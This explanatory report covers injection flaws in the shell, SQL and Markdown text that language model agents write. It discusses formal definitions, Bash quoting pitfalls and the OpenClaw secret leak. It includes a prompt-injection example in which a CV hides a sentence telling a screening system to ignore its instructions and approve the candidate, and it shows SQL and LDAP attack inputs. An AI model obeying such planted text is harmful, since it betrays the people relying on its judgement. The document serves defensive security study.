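# Injection flaws in the shell, SQL and markup text that language model agents write

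## How an agent's text reaches an interpreter

An injection flaw is a software fault that lets text meant as data change the instructions a program carries out. In the best-known cases, a website pastes what a visitor types into a form into a database query, and the database runs a different query from the one the programmer intended. Most of the literature is about attackers, who have exploited such flaws since the 1990s.

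An agent is a language model connected to tools, and much of its work is writing strings for other programs. It writes commands for a shell, the program that runs what a user types at a terminal; queries in SQL, the language of most databases; and HTML or Markdown for a browser or chat window to display. Each of these programs is an *interpreter*, which here means any program that parses text and acts on it. An agent's string can go wrong when the interpreter processes it, even if no attacker is involved.

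### From characters to action

An interpreter starts with a row of characters that has no structure marked on it. Take this shell command, which sorts the lines of one file and puts the result in another:

```
sort names.txt > sorted.txt
```

GNU's *Shell Operation* lists what Bash, a widely used shell, does with such a line. Bash breaks the string into words and operators, known as tokens. It then parses the tokens into commands, performs expansions (such as replacing `*.txt` with the names of matching files), sets up any redirections of input and output, and runs the result. The example has three words and one operator, `>`. Bash parses them into a structure called the *parse tree*, which here consists of one command, `sort`, with one argument, and an instruction to send the output to a file. Bash removes the `>` and the file name after it before `sort` starts. `sort` receives an *argument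 vector*, or argv, which is the list of separate strings that an operating system passes to a program it starts. Here the two strings are `sort` and `names.txt`.

Databases work similarly. According to PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*, a query reaches the database as plain text, and the parser either builds a parse tree from it or returns an error. The tokens are different (key words, identifiers, literals, special symbols), but everything the database does afterwards depends on the tree.

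The `>` in the example is a *metacharacter*, a character that the interpreter reads as structure rather than content. The same characters also appear in ordinary text. A user can name a file `a > b.txt`, but the command `sort a > b.txt` will look for a file called `a` and overwrite one called `b.txt`. GNU's *Quoting* states that a shell metacharacter must be quoted to represent itself, and Bash has four mechanisms for this. The command `sort 'a > b.txt'` sorts the right file. But the single quote is now a metacharacter too, and it is also the apostrophe, which is common in ordinary text.

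### The surname O'Brien

Suppose a program stores customers' surnames in a database. Its programmer has written a *template*, the fixed part of a command, with a *slot* where the value goes:

```
INSERT INTO customers (surname) VALUES ('[surname]');
```

The single quotes mark off a string literal, a piece of text that the database should store or compare and otherwise leave alone. For Smith this works. For O'Brien the program produces

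```
INSERT INTO customers (surname) VALUES ('O'Brien');
```

and the database reads it from left to right. The first quote opens a literal, `O` is its content, and the apostrophe closes it. `Brien` now stands outside any literal, so the database takes it for an identifier, such as the name of a column. The quote after `Brien` opens a second literal, which takes in the closing parenthesis and the semicolon and never ends. The database returns a syntax error, and O'Brien is not in the table.

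The failure is hard to blame on anyone. The customer gave his name, the database applied SQL's rules correctly, and the template works for nearly every surname. It would have worked for this one too if a word processor had first changed the straight apostrophe to a curly one, which SQL does not treat as a quote mark.

The documentation of SQLite, a small database engine built into many applications, makes the same point with the text "It's a happy day!" and offers a formatting function that doubles each apostrophe. SQL reads two adjacent single quotes inside a literal as one apostrophe, as in the PostgreSQL manual's example, `'Dianne''s horse'`. Rewriting a value so that the interpreter reads its metacharacters as content is called *escaping*. The database reads `'O''Brien'` as the seven-character surname `O'Brien`.

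The unescaped name caused a *structural injection*, because text meant as a value changed the structure of the input, in this case so much that the parser could not build a tree. It is also an *accidental injection*, because ordinary data caused it, with no attacker involved.

A syntax error is better than a silently wrong result, because somebody will see it. Suppose a programmer forgets the quotes around a date and asks for orders where `day > 2026-12-05`. The database reads the hyphens as minus signs and compares each day with the number 2009. Some engines reject the comparison because the types do not match. SQLite runs it and returns the wrong orders without reporting an error.

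### One action, traced

In an agent, a language model writes much of the text that fills such slots, and often the whole command, but it executes nothing itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls its tools. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, according to the product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model emits a structured request, the application extracts the arguments and runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Other companies divide the work between model and application in the same way.

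*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an exchange with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. Codex CLI runs on the user's own machine. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a file called `README.md`. The harness puts this request into a message in JSON, a common text format for structured data, along with general instructions, a list of the available tools and the working directory. OpenAI's server turns the message into a prompt and the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces more tokens, and the server converts them back into text.

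Some of that text is a request to use a tool named `shell`. Its arguments arrive like this, with the directory left out:

```
"arguments": "{\"command\":\"cat README.md\", ...}"
```

The backslashes escape the inner quote marks, because one JSON object is stored as a string inside another. After decoding, the harness has the string `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. A shell parses and runs it. The file begins with an HTML tag, so the result is HTML, which the harness places in another JSON string and appends to the conversation. The server builds a longer prompt, the model runs again, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without a tool call. If the user's window formats Markdown, another program parses that message.

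| Text | Program that parses it | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's raw output | Tool-call parser | Tool name and argument text |
| The argument text | JSON decoder | Named fields, among them `command` |
| `cat README.md` | Shell | A program and one argument |
| The request carrying the file's contents | JSON decoder on the server | One long string, which joins the prompt |
| The final message | Markdown renderer, if there is one | Headings, links, code |

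For a query tool, the program in the third row would be a database. The program in any row may recover something other than what the sender put in. A *parser differential*, in which two programs recover different structures from the same string, can arise whenever one program checks a string that another will execute.

A tool call starts out as ordinary generated text in a format that varies between models. vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models on a server, and its manual page *Tool Calling* lists more than twenty parsers for different model families. Some models write their calls in JSON, others as a Python list or between XML tags, and one parser looks for calls in four different styles. Developers can switch on *grammar-constrained decoding*, which at each step blocks every token that would violate a given grammar. Without it, arguments may be malformed, according to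 the manual. If arguments fail to decode as JSON, the parser that vLLM uses for OpenAI's open-weight models logs an error and passes them on as raw text.

Even perfect JSON settles little about the third row, because a JSON decoder treats the command as just a string. The object `{"command": "sort a > b.txt"}` is valid whether the model meant to sort the file `a` or a file named `a > b.txt`. A *typed tool interface*, which receives named, typed fields instead of one string to be parsed as a command, would keep the file name separate from the operator. Bolin's post contains both designs, perhaps by oversight. The published definition of the shell tool declares `command` as an array, which a harness could pass to the operating system as an argument vector without a shell, but the sample call gives `command` as a single string.

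Command strings persist for practical reasons. Bash is one of the tools for which Anthropic publishes a fixed interface, and Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those interfaces, so the model calls them more reliably than custom equivalents. Tool calls are also common. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, by von Hippel and Miyazono, cites a company that hosts language models for others and reports that about a third of its customers' requests involve tool calls.

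### Language-theoretic security

The title of that last paper refers to *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, which studies security flaws as flaws in parsing and producing formal languages (a formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules). The technologist Meredith Patterson and the cryptographer Len Sassaman created the approach, according to Dark Reading, and its first articles appeared in 2011. LANGSEC's *Language-theoretic Security* states its central demand, that programmers treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language and write the input-handling code as a recognizer for that language. Programmers usually scatter checks through the program instead and hope those are enough.

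Most LangSec work concerns buggy parsers, but the database that rejected O'Brien had no bug. Poll (2018), in *Strings Considered Harmful*, puts such cases in a separate class, in which one program carelessly forwards input to a second, which parses it correctly but in an unexpected way. The fault then lies in the program that produced the string. An *unparser* is code that turns a structure into a string which should parse back to the same structure. Poll points out that gluing strings together is a form of unparsing, so the surname program was an unparser, and its output was wrong for every name with an apostrophe.

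*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes a sender who encodes a message M as a string E(M), which the receiver then decodes. The danger lies wherever the decoded message D(E(M)) differs from M. The paper is about people who exploit this difference, but the formula also covers accidents. An Irish surname containing an apostrophe can trigger by chance the same difference that an attacker could find by searching.

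### Three failures that look alike

When an agent does something harmful with a tool, the model may have been misled by its input, the model may have chosen a bad action, or the interpreter may have parsed a string in an unintended way. All three can cause the same damage, such as a deleted file, but they need largely different remedies.

*Prompt injection* is the name for text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. David C warns against treating this as a relative of SQL injection. A database distinguishes instructions from data, so a programmer can send a value separately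 and the database will never read it as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token from text, without that distinction, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed. An agent loses the database's protection, however, when it writes a whole query, values included, as one string.

A model can also make a bad choice without being misled. For example, an agent asked to free disk space might delete a folder that the user still needs. The shell parses the command as intended, so quoting would not prevent the deletion.

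In the O'Brien example, the program is correctly meant to add one customer, but the text it sends has a different structure or no valid structure. Von Hippel and Miyazono's category of accidental risks, which covers mistakes by AI systems, is broad enough to include both this error and the deleted folder. This report separates the two by comparing the parse tree that the interpreter built with the structure that the writer of the string intended. They match in the folder example but not in the surname example. The same comparison helps classify some attacks. Von Hippel and Miyazono mention one in which an attacker's text persuades a model to write harmful SQL, which the tool then runs unchanged. They describe it as SQL injection by way of prompt injection, but by this comparison it is prompt injection alone, because the database builds the tree that the model's query calls for.

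The comparison is easy when a programmer has written a template, since the template shows where the value should begin and end. It is harder when a model writes the entire command, because the intended structure is not written down and an observer has to infer it from the task. Unlike the surname program, a model that can write SQL can also produce `O''Brien` unprompted, and may do so nearly every time, so its failure rate depends on how good an unparser it is. But harnesses contain templates too, and if ordinary code pastes a model's sensible sentence between two quote marks, the model's ability to write correct SQL does not help.

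If the model is honestly trying to do what the user asked, and everyone who wrote the files, records and web pages it reads was honest too, there are no prompt injection attacks, and the model's only bad choices are errors of judgement. Will strings still reach interpreters with a structure that nobody intended, and if so, how much can a better model do about it?

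## What makes a string an injection

Comparing parse trees requires both the interpreter's tree and the intended one. Any parser for the language can produce the interpreter's tree, but the intended tree is harder to obtain. Researchers have tried several ways to define it or do without it, always assuming a human programmer.

### One value, one subtree

A grammar is a set of rules for building strings. Its *terminals* are the symbols that appear in the finished string. Its *nonterminals*, such as "condition" or "statement", are placeholders that the rules expand until only terminals remain. A nonterminal and everything it expands into form a subtree of the parse tree.

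Su and Wassermann based the first formal definition of these attacks on that fact in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006). They treat a web application as a function that joins the programmer's constant strings to inputs, some of which may have been filtered, for example by escaping. The resulting query is an attack if it parses and at least one input does not fill exactly one subtree of a permitted kind in the parse tree. The programmer chooses the permitted kinds, such as numbers, names or whole conditions.

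Their main example is an online shop that looks up a customer's stored cards:

```
... WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=[type]
```

If the card type is `2`, the input is a single number that fills one leaf of the parse tree. With the textbook input `2 OR 1=1`, the query still parses. AND binds more tightly than OR, so the database groups the name test with `cardtype=2` on one side of the OR and puts `1=1`, which is always true, on the other. The input now lies in two branches, and the smallest subtree that contains all of it also contains text written by the programmer. The programmer had escaped every quote mark, but this did not help because the query puts no quotes around the number.

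Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a program called SQLCheck. It surrounds each input with random marker strings, then parses the query with a modified grammar in which the text between a pair of markers must form one permitted subtree. They tested it on five web applications, each with versions in two programming languages. In both languages, it blocked all 18,424 attack requests, allowed all 3,824 legitimate ones, and added about three milliseconds per query.

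By this definition, the surname O'Brien pasted between two quote marks is not an injection, because the query does not parse. Su and Wassermann wanted to exclude queries that would fail to execute anyway, which is reasonable when the subject is attacks. But the definition then leaves out the failed query that kept a customer out of the table. The unquoted date `2026-12-05` is not an injection either, because it parses as a subtraction that fills one subtree, and Su and Wassermann permitted arithmetic expressions in their tests.

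### Values and code

Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, object that input can fill a single subtree and still run code. If a slot for a PIN receives `exit()`, the input fills exactly one subtree, so the definition allows it, and the database calls a function. The definition also rejects some harmless queries. An application may join a file name and an extension from the user into one string literal, `'f.e'`. SQLCheck would reject this query because neither input is a complete literal.

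Their own definition divides the symbols of a program into values and code. A value is a term that needs no further evaluation, such as the number 7 or a quoted string, and it is *closed* if it contains no variables that still need a value. Every symbol outside a closed value is code. An injection occurs when at least one symbol from an untrusted source ends up as code in the program the application sends out. By this standard the date is an injection, since its hyphens end up as code. To cover accidents, though, one has to mark all data as untrusted, including data from honest people.

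Ray and Ligatti deliberately leave the programmer's intentions out of their definition, because they consider it subjective whether an input is malicious or unexpected, and because the code may not reflect what the programmer meant. As a result, some injections are wanted. For example, an injection occurs whenever somebody uses phpMyAdmin, a tool into which people type database commands, as designed.

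They also prove that, in a simplified version of SQL, if an application always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query, then some input will cause an injection, whatever the rest of the query looks like. For each kind of value that the slot might hold, the proof gives a longer expression that fits the same place. How often ordinary names and dates cause injections is an empirical question that the proof doesn't address.

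### Every string that fits the slot

Both definitions apply to one query at a time. In *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, Alata and Gimenez (2025) instead assess the template before any value is inserted, and they reintroduce the intention as a grammar symbol.

Take a template with one slot. It consists of a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*. The developer's *intent*, written ι, is the symbol or sequence of symbols that should go between them, such as "string" or "condition". Two sets of strings then matter:

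- *F* contains every string *w* for which *pws* is valid in the language. These are the strings that fit the slot.
- *E* contains every string that the grammar can derive from ι. These are the strings the developer expects.

The template is *intent-equivalent* to ι if the grammar's start symbol derives *p*ι*s* and *F* equals *E*. In other words, only the intent fits between *p* and *s*.

Alata and Gimenez's running example is LDAP, a protocol for searching directories of users. They simplify its query language to six rules:

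```
S → (s=s)     a comparison
S → (!S)      not
S → (&L)      and
S → (|L)      or
L → S         a list with one member
L → LS        a longer list
```

The terminal `s` stands for any alphanumeric string. Suppose a developer writes the template `(&(uid=[name])(passwd=1234))` and expects a plain string in the slot. *E* then contains only `s`. But `foo)(loc=bar` fits the slot too, and produces

```
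(&(uid=foo)(loc=bar)(passwd=1234))
```

which is a valid query with three conditions where the developer wrote two. *F* is larger than *E*, so the template fails. This particular query does no harm, since it only narrows the search. Su and Wassermann would reject it too, because the input is spread over two comparisons, and so would Ray and Ligatti, because its parentheses are code.

A whole grammar can have a stronger property, *intent-security*. It is intent-secure for ι if every template with a place for ι is intent-equivalent to ι. Developers using such a language could safely paste values into any template without knowing anything about injection.

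### Languages that cannot be safe

Few languages in use come close to that. Alata and Gimenez sort the possibilities by language type. A *regular* language is one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. A *context-free* language can also have structures nested to any depth, such as matching parentheses. An *LR(0)* grammar is a simple kind of context-free grammar that lets a parser read text from left to right without looking ahead. The simplified LDAP grammar is LR(0).

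| Language | Can an algorithm check one known template against a known intent? | Are all templates safe with one slot? | With two or more slots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes | An algorithm can decide | An algorithm can decide |
| Infinite, regular | Yes | Never | Never |
| Infinite, LR(0) grammar | Yes | No algorithm decides every case | Never |
| Infinite, any context-free grammar | Only if the intent contains no nonterminals | No algorithm decides every case | Never |

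"Never" in the table means that every such language has at least one unsafe template. Many of its other templates may be fine.

The result for regular languages follows from the limited memory of the machines that recognize them, which have a fixed number of states. When such a machine reads a long enough string, it must return to a state it has already been in. If it accepts the string, it will also accept it with the text between the two visits removed or repeated any number of times. So if a developer replaces that text with a slot meant for one copy, two copies will also fit. In the comma-separated list `Paris, [place], Rome`, the slot is meant for one place, but `Washington, D.C.` also fits and adds two items instead of one.

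Few people write programs in a regular language, but most programming languages contain regular parts, such as lists separated by commas, commands separated by semicolons, and conditions joined by OR. Alata and Gimenez show that one infinite regular part is enough to make the whole language insecure. They attribute the classic SQL and shell injections to such repeatable parts.

When a language allows nesting, a template with one slot can be safe. The paper's toy language consists of some number of a's, then `cd`, then the same number of b's. The template `aa[ ]cdbbb` accepts only a single `a`, because the three b's fix the count. But in `aa[ ]cd[ ]bb`, where the developer expects `a` and `b`, the pair `aa` and `bb` also fits, because the second value can close whatever the first opens. Every infinite context-free language without one-slot problems has this two-slot problem, because it must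 contain some structure that can nest inside itself. In the LDAP login form, an attacker can use the two slots together to move the password test to where it no longer matters. Two ordinary values will rarely match up like this, so the result is presumably more important for attacks than for accidents.

Alata and Gimenez prove that the unexpected strings of an LR(0) grammar can form any set that a computer program can list. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever list anything, so none can tell, for every LR(0) grammar, whether unexpected strings exist. Despite this undecidability, the question can still be easy to answer for individual grammars, such as the LDAP grammar, which the example with `foo` shows to be insecure.

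Limiting message sizes would help, because the proofs depend on repeating something without limit. A language with bounded messages is finite, so an algorithm can check whether it is secure, although it may not be. A length field works differently, by specifying where the value ends before the value begins. If a format wrote the surname as `7:O'Brien`, the receiver would count seven characters and ignore the apostrophe. The count has to be right, which is a reason to let ordinary code do the counting.

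The third measure is to use unique delimiters. If each grammar rule begins and ends with symbols that occur nowhere else in the grammar, the text on either side of a single slot determines what can go into it. Alata and Gimenez rewrite the list 1, 2, 3 as `[1, [2, <3>]]`, where the number of closing brackets after the slot fixes the number of elements. Templates with two slots are still unsafe, and a comment that runs to the end of the line would let an input hide the rest of the template. Alata and Gimenez find the notation too cumbersome for mainstream languages and recommend it for small, specialised ones. They also prove that removing rules from an unambiguous grammar never adds unexpected strings, which formally supports restricting grammars.

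The two-slot theorem also applies to new languages for agents. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Hugo O'Connor presented CBCL, a language for messages between agents that stays within a well-behaved class of context-free languages. Machine-checked proofs cover its limits on expansion and resources and the protection of its core vocabulary. These proofs do not make it safe to paste values into a message with two slots unless the limits also keep the set of possible messages finite.

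### The missing template

The table's column on known templates is the most useful in practice. The developer of the surname program wrote `VALUES ('[surname]')` once, so a tool could check that line once and the result would hold for every future customer. In their first paper, Alata and Gimenez proved that such checks were possible but gave no efficient algorithm. At the same LangSec workshop they presented JunId, a faster method for a central step in finding injection flaws in source code.

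An agent with a general query tool has no line in its source code that inserts a value into a query. When a user asks it to add O'Brien, the model writes the whole `INSERT` statement with the surname already inside. It may write the next statement, for Smith, with the columns in a different order. Nothing in either statement marks where the value begins and ends or which grammar symbol it was supposed to be. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the surname may appear there, but that prose doesn't give the query's intended parse tree. A person can usually infer the intention from the task, but a checking program has only the string.

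The definitions give very different answers for that string. Under Alata and Gimenez's definition, the only template is the harness's, which has no prefix or suffix, just one slot for an entire statement. The matching intent is the grammar's start symbol. The strings that fit the slot and the strings that the start symbol derives are both the set of all valid SQL statements, so *F* equals *E* and the tool passes the test whatever the model writes.

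Ray and Ligatti's definition can classify all of an agent's SQL statements as injections or none of them, depending on whether the model counts as a trusted source. If the model is untrusted, so is every character it writes. Since every SQL statement contains some code, every statement the model writes is then an injection, and the agent is in the position of a phpMyAdmin user. The same happens under a variant they discuss, which trusts only text that a programmer put into the application.

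Suppose instead that the model is a trusted part of the application. Then only characters copied from untrusted input count as untrusted, and a language model doesn't copy in that sense, because it computes each token anew even when the token matches one in the prompt. So no statement is ever an injection, even one in which a customer's surname has become SQL operators. Ray and Ligatti also offer a broader version, which marks everything computed from untrusted data. But each token a model writes depends on the whole prompt, so a single untrusted email in the prompt would taint every later command, and each would again count as an injection.

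Su and Wassermann face a similar choice. Everything passes if their policy permits a whole statement as input, and otherwise everything fails. They acknowledge that their definition takes the constant strings as a record of what the programmer intended, because programmers rarely supply any other specification. A command written entirely by a model has no constant strings, so it lacks that record.

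Research on prompt injection has the same gap. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same controls but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal. The paper gives machine-checked verdicts on 25 small example agents. Its definition excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no plan fixed in advance for a reference agent to follow. The other three definitions likewise cannot be applied without a template.

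One solution is for the agent to restore the template by passing values separately from the command, as bound parameters for a database or an argument vector for a program. If the agent still writes whole commands, someone else has to specify what each command is meant to do.

### Is this just a bug?

A model that writes `'O'Brien'` in a SQL query has made a syntax error, as a junior programmer might. The database will return an error, the harness will pass it to the model, and the model will try again. Injection may therefore seem to need no theory.

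For that case the objection is largely right, and it matters little whether the mistake is called a bug or an injection. But quoting errors tend to appear later than most bugs. A misspelt column name fails for every customer, so the first test finds it, while a query with a missing escape works for Smith, Jones and Garcia and fails months later for O'Brien. Even then it may not produce an error message, as with the unquoted date. The people who supply the data also determine, knowingly or not, when the query fails. Fixing the error for O'Brien therefore removes an opening for an attacker, which correcting a column name usually does not.

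The objection does show that the idea is harder to apply to agents. The surname program handles every name in the same way, so we can say that it works for Smith and fails for O'Brien. A model has the name in its input before it writes the command, and may escape an apostrophe only when it detects one. A single command therefore can't show whether the structure of the model's commands depends on the data, because that requires knowing what the model would have written for other names.

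Ray and Ligatti's concept of *code interference* suits this situation better than their main definition. Code interference occurs when a change in the untrusted input alone can change the code in the output. Testing for it requires two runs but no template. An experimenter can give an agent the same request once with the name Smith and once with O'Brien, parse both commands, and check whether they differ anywhere except in the content of one literal. The experimenter needs to count unparseable commands separately, since the definition covers only valid ones.

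The condition is too strict as a general rule for software. Ray and Ligatti give the example of an application that correctly adds a multiplication to its query when the user wants a balance in another currency. Agents also vary their wording from run to run, so one pair of commands proves little, and the experimenter has to repeat each request many times. But the strictness is useful for values like surnames, which should never affect the structure of a query. The experimenter also knows the right answer, and can check whether the tree contains a string literal whose content is `O'Brien`.

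### Two boundaries

Structural injection happens at an agent's *output boundary*, where the model's text enters an interpreter, whereas prompt injection happens at the *input boundary*, where text enters the model's prompt.

David C's warning against equating prompt injection with SQL injection concerns the boundary between instructions and data in a model's input. Developers can mark passages as data or train a model to prioritize certain instructions, but he does not expect such measures to fully separate the two. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can manipulate into misusing its privileges. His main remedy is ordinary software that limits what the whole system can do, however the model interprets its input.

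In *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes the problem as a confusion between quoting words and saying them. The team asks whether anyone has formally defined how quoting should work for a language model, and the post's author has not seen a counterpart to SQL's prepared statements. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents in a small formal language, traces the weakness to using one conversation for both untrusted emails and tool calls.

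Injection is much better defined at the output boundary. SQL and the shell have published quoting rules, and a parser can determine a given string's parse tree. But preventing injection at one boundary does not prevent it at the other. A file name such as `a > b.txt` contains no instructions to the model, yet the shell will treat the `>` as a redirection if the name is unquoted. The sentence hidden in David C's CV example needs no metacharacters, so perfect escaping would deliver it to the model unchanged.

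Von Hippel and Miyazono argue for treating model output as a problem of formal languages. The first part of their argument concerns structured output, where an application asks a model for JSON or a similar format and then parses the answer. About 21 percent of requests at the hosting company they consulted were for structured output. Developers build the parsers piece by piece, as users ask for features, and usually run them in the same place as the main application. Nothing guarantees what the model will send these parsers, which is the situation LangSec was created for.

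A typical database tool runs the SQL it receives without first checking that it belongs to a smaller, safe language. Von Hippel and Miyazono want developers to write down rules such as "this tool never deletes data" and have a program check each command against them. They acknowledge that their evidence about practice is thin. They surveyed five start-up founders, of whom four used structured output and one had written a custom parser. Their argument does not depend on the survey, since the tools do parse and execute what models write.

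Rules of this kind also avoid part of the missing-template problem, because a checker can detect a deletion from the parse tree without any information about intent. But the query with the unquoted date would satisfy any reasonable policy for a read-only tool, even though it returns the wrong orders.

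## Shell commands that go wrong without an attacker

A database acts on the parse tree it has built, but Bash keeps rewriting a command after parsing it. Before starting the program, Bash replaces variables with their values, runs embedded commands, and can split one word into several. A command can therefore have the parse tree its writer intended and still pass the wrong arguments to the program. Comparing a shell command's intended structure with its actual one requires following the string through to the argument vector.

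### From the command line to the argument vector

Suppose a user asks an agent to print a file named `Meeting notes.txt`. The obvious command, `cat Meeting notes.txt`, fails, because Bash divides the line into words at the spaces. `cat` receives two file names, `Meeting` and `notes.txt`, and if the second happens to exist, it prints the wrong notes. Either kind of quote mark keeps the name together. They differ in which other characters they turn into plain content:

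| Character | Outside quotes | In double quotes | In single quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Separates words | Content | Content |
| `*`, `?` or `[` | Filename pattern | Content | Content |
| `~` at the start of a word | Home directory | Content | Content |
| `$` | Can start an expansion | Can start an expansion | Content |
| Backtick | Runs a command | Runs a command | Content |
| Apostrophe | Opens a quotation | Content | Ends the quotation |

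Once Bash has found the words and operators, it carries out the expansions. A dollar sign followed by a name stands for the value of a variable, and `$1`, `$2` and so on stand for the arguments someone gave to a script. Now take an agent that has changed a figure in a project and records the change with Git, the program most developers use to keep a history of their files:

```
git commit -m "Raise the lunch allowance to $15"
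```

Without braces, Bash takes only one digit after the dollar sign, so it reads `$15` as the variable `$1` followed by a 5. An agent's command normally has no script arguments, so `$1` is empty and the project's history records the new allowance as 5. Because `$0` holds the name of the shell, a price of $0.99 becomes `bash.99` or something like it, and Git reports success in both cases.

Bash then performs word splitting, which breaks the results of unquoted expansions at spaces, tabs and line breaks. If an agent stores a file name correctly with `file='Meeting notes.txt'` but then runs `cat $file`, `cat` looks for two files, `Meeting` and `notes.txt`. The agent has to quote the variable as well, as in `cat "$file"`. Word splitting doesn't turn a `>` inside a variable into a redirection, because Bash identifies operators before it expands variables. If the variable contains the name `a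 > b.txt`, `cat $file` looks for three files, one of them called `>`, and overwrites nothing. If the agent writes the same name unquoted in the command itself, as in `cat a > b.txt`, Bash overwrites `b.txt`.

Bash then looks for filename patterns. In an unquoted word, square brackets list the characters that may appear in one position, so the argument in `cat report[1].txt` matches the file `report1.txt`. If no such file exists, Bash by default leaves the word as it is, and `cat` prints the file named `report[1].txt`. The command works until somebody adds a file called `report1.txt`, then prints that file instead. The error is hard to find by testing because the command's structure depends on the contents of a directory as well as on the command's text.

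Finally Bash removes the quote marks and passes the remaining strings to the program. By convention, a program treats a string that begins with a dash as an option. A user who wants to sort a file named `-notes.txt` might get this command from an agent:

```
sort '-notes.txt'
```

The quotes make no difference, since `sort` never receives them. It interprets `-n` as the option for numerical order and `-o` as the option to write the result to a file, with the remaining text, `tes.txt`, as the file's name. Writing `./-notes.txt` avoids the problem, because the name still refers to the same file but no longer starts with a dash. Bash passed the intended argument vector, but the program's own option parser misread it. An agent that bypasses the shell and passes an argument vector directly avoids the earlier failures but can still have this one.

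All of these mechanisms occur in practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *QuoteBench*, a test of Bash commands written by models, with a collection of 86 incidents from their own sessions with coding agents and 17 from public bug reports. The collection includes errors involving spaces, filename patterns, leading dashes, dollar signs and backticks, but it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

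### Backticks in prose

Agents constantly use both Markdown and Bash, which give backticks incompatible meanings. Markdown displays the text between a pair of backticks as code, while Bash runs that text as a command and puts the command's output in its place, even inside double quotes.

People discovered the problem before agents did. In *A reminder to use single quotes when writing commit messages* (Eren, 2023), the programmer Eda Eren tried the following command:

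```
git commit -m "Add `which cp` thing"
```

The command `which cp` prints the location of the program that copies files, so Git stored the message "Add /bin/cp thing". If the backticks had contained a function name, such as `doThis`, Bash would normally have found no command with that name. It would have printed an error, replaced the backticked text with nothing and run Git anyway, and the stored message would have been "Add function". A harness that checks only whether Git succeeded would record a success.

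Models are especially likely to write such commands because they usually answer users in Markdown, with backticks around the names of functions, files and commands. Commit messages and bug reports are full of such names. A developer can't simply train this habit away, because the backticks are often correct in the finished text. GitHub, which hosts many software projects, displays bug reports as Markdown. The backticks cause problems only when the text passes through a shell on its way there.

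Developers put backticks around commands, so the text that Bash executes is often a working command. Given the report "`make test` fails on Windows", Bash will run the tests and paste their output into the sentence. It would also run a command that appears in a warning never to run it. Human developers often type such text into a web form or an editor, where no shell parses it, but an agent with a shell tool tends to file the report from the command line.

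Eren recommends single quotes for every commit message, with or without code in it. This works for her example, but English has apostrophes. Consider:

```
git commit -m 'Don't print `date` if it isn't needed'
```

The first quotation ends after `Don`, and the next begins after `isn`. The text between the two apostrophes, including the backticks, is unquoted, so Bash runs `date`. With a single apostrophe, the quote marks would not pair up and Bash would report an error. Two apostrophes are worse because the marks pair up and Bash runs the line. Double quotes protect apostrophes but leave backticks active, so a message with both needs escaping whichever quotes the model chooses.

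### The OpenClaw leak

On 5 March 2026 the security firm GoPlus disclosed an accident of this kind, in which an OpenClaw agent published somebody's secrets, including passwords, while creating a GitHub issue (a bug report or request on a project's page). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and often control through chat apps. The account comes from Coinlive, which relays a report by the news outlet BlockBeats.

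The AI-generated text for the issue contained the word `set` in backticks. `set` is an ordinary programming term, but it is also a Bash command that prints the shell's variables when run without arguments. Bash ran the command and inserted its output in place of the word. The agent then published the result, which contained more than 100 lines of sensitive information, including Telegram keys and authentication tokens.

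These secrets were in *environment variables*, named values that a program passes to every program it starts. Developers commonly store keys in them to keep the keys out of the source code. An agent needs keys for its model and for the services it works with, and every shell it opens inherits them unless the harness removes them. To address both causes of the leak, GoPlus recommends calling GitHub's programming interface instead of assembling shell commands, and isolating environment variables so that each task has only what it needs. It also advises disabling high-risk execution modes and having a person review critical operations.

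Human review may be the weakest of these measures against this error. A reviewer would have seen a paragraph with one word in backticks, which looks like formatting to anyone used to Markdown. A policy against destructive commands would not have helped either, because `set` without arguments changes nothing and the agent was supposed to publish an issue.

Coinlive does not quote the command, so it is unclear how far a better model would have prevented the leak. If the model wrote the entire command, it made a quoting error that a more careful model might have avoided. But OpenClaw's own code may have pasted the model's text between double quotes in a fixed command. In that case, the issue the model wrote was fine, and the model could have prevented the leak only by avoiding backticks or by guessing that it had to escape them. GoPlus's warning against concatenating commands fits the second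 explanation slightly better but does not rule out the first.

### Telling the model how to quote

The easiest response to such accidents is to add a sentence to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a harness sends to the model. *Secure CLI Patterns*, re:cinq's guide to safe commands in agent prompts, lists backticks inside double-quoted text as dangerous. It notes that an agent may copy text from existing issues, where backticks are normal formatting, so the metacharacters need not come from the model.

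The guide also covers the *heredoc*, a way of including several lines of text in a command. The writer chooses a marker, often `EOF`, and Bash treats everything up to a line containing only that marker as the text. Bash expands dollar signs and backticks in the text if the command introduces the marker as `<<EOF`, but leaves them alone if the marker is quoted, as in `<<'EOF'`. Without the quotes, Bash tries to run a code name written in backticks as a command, even if the name appears fifty lines below the opening marker.

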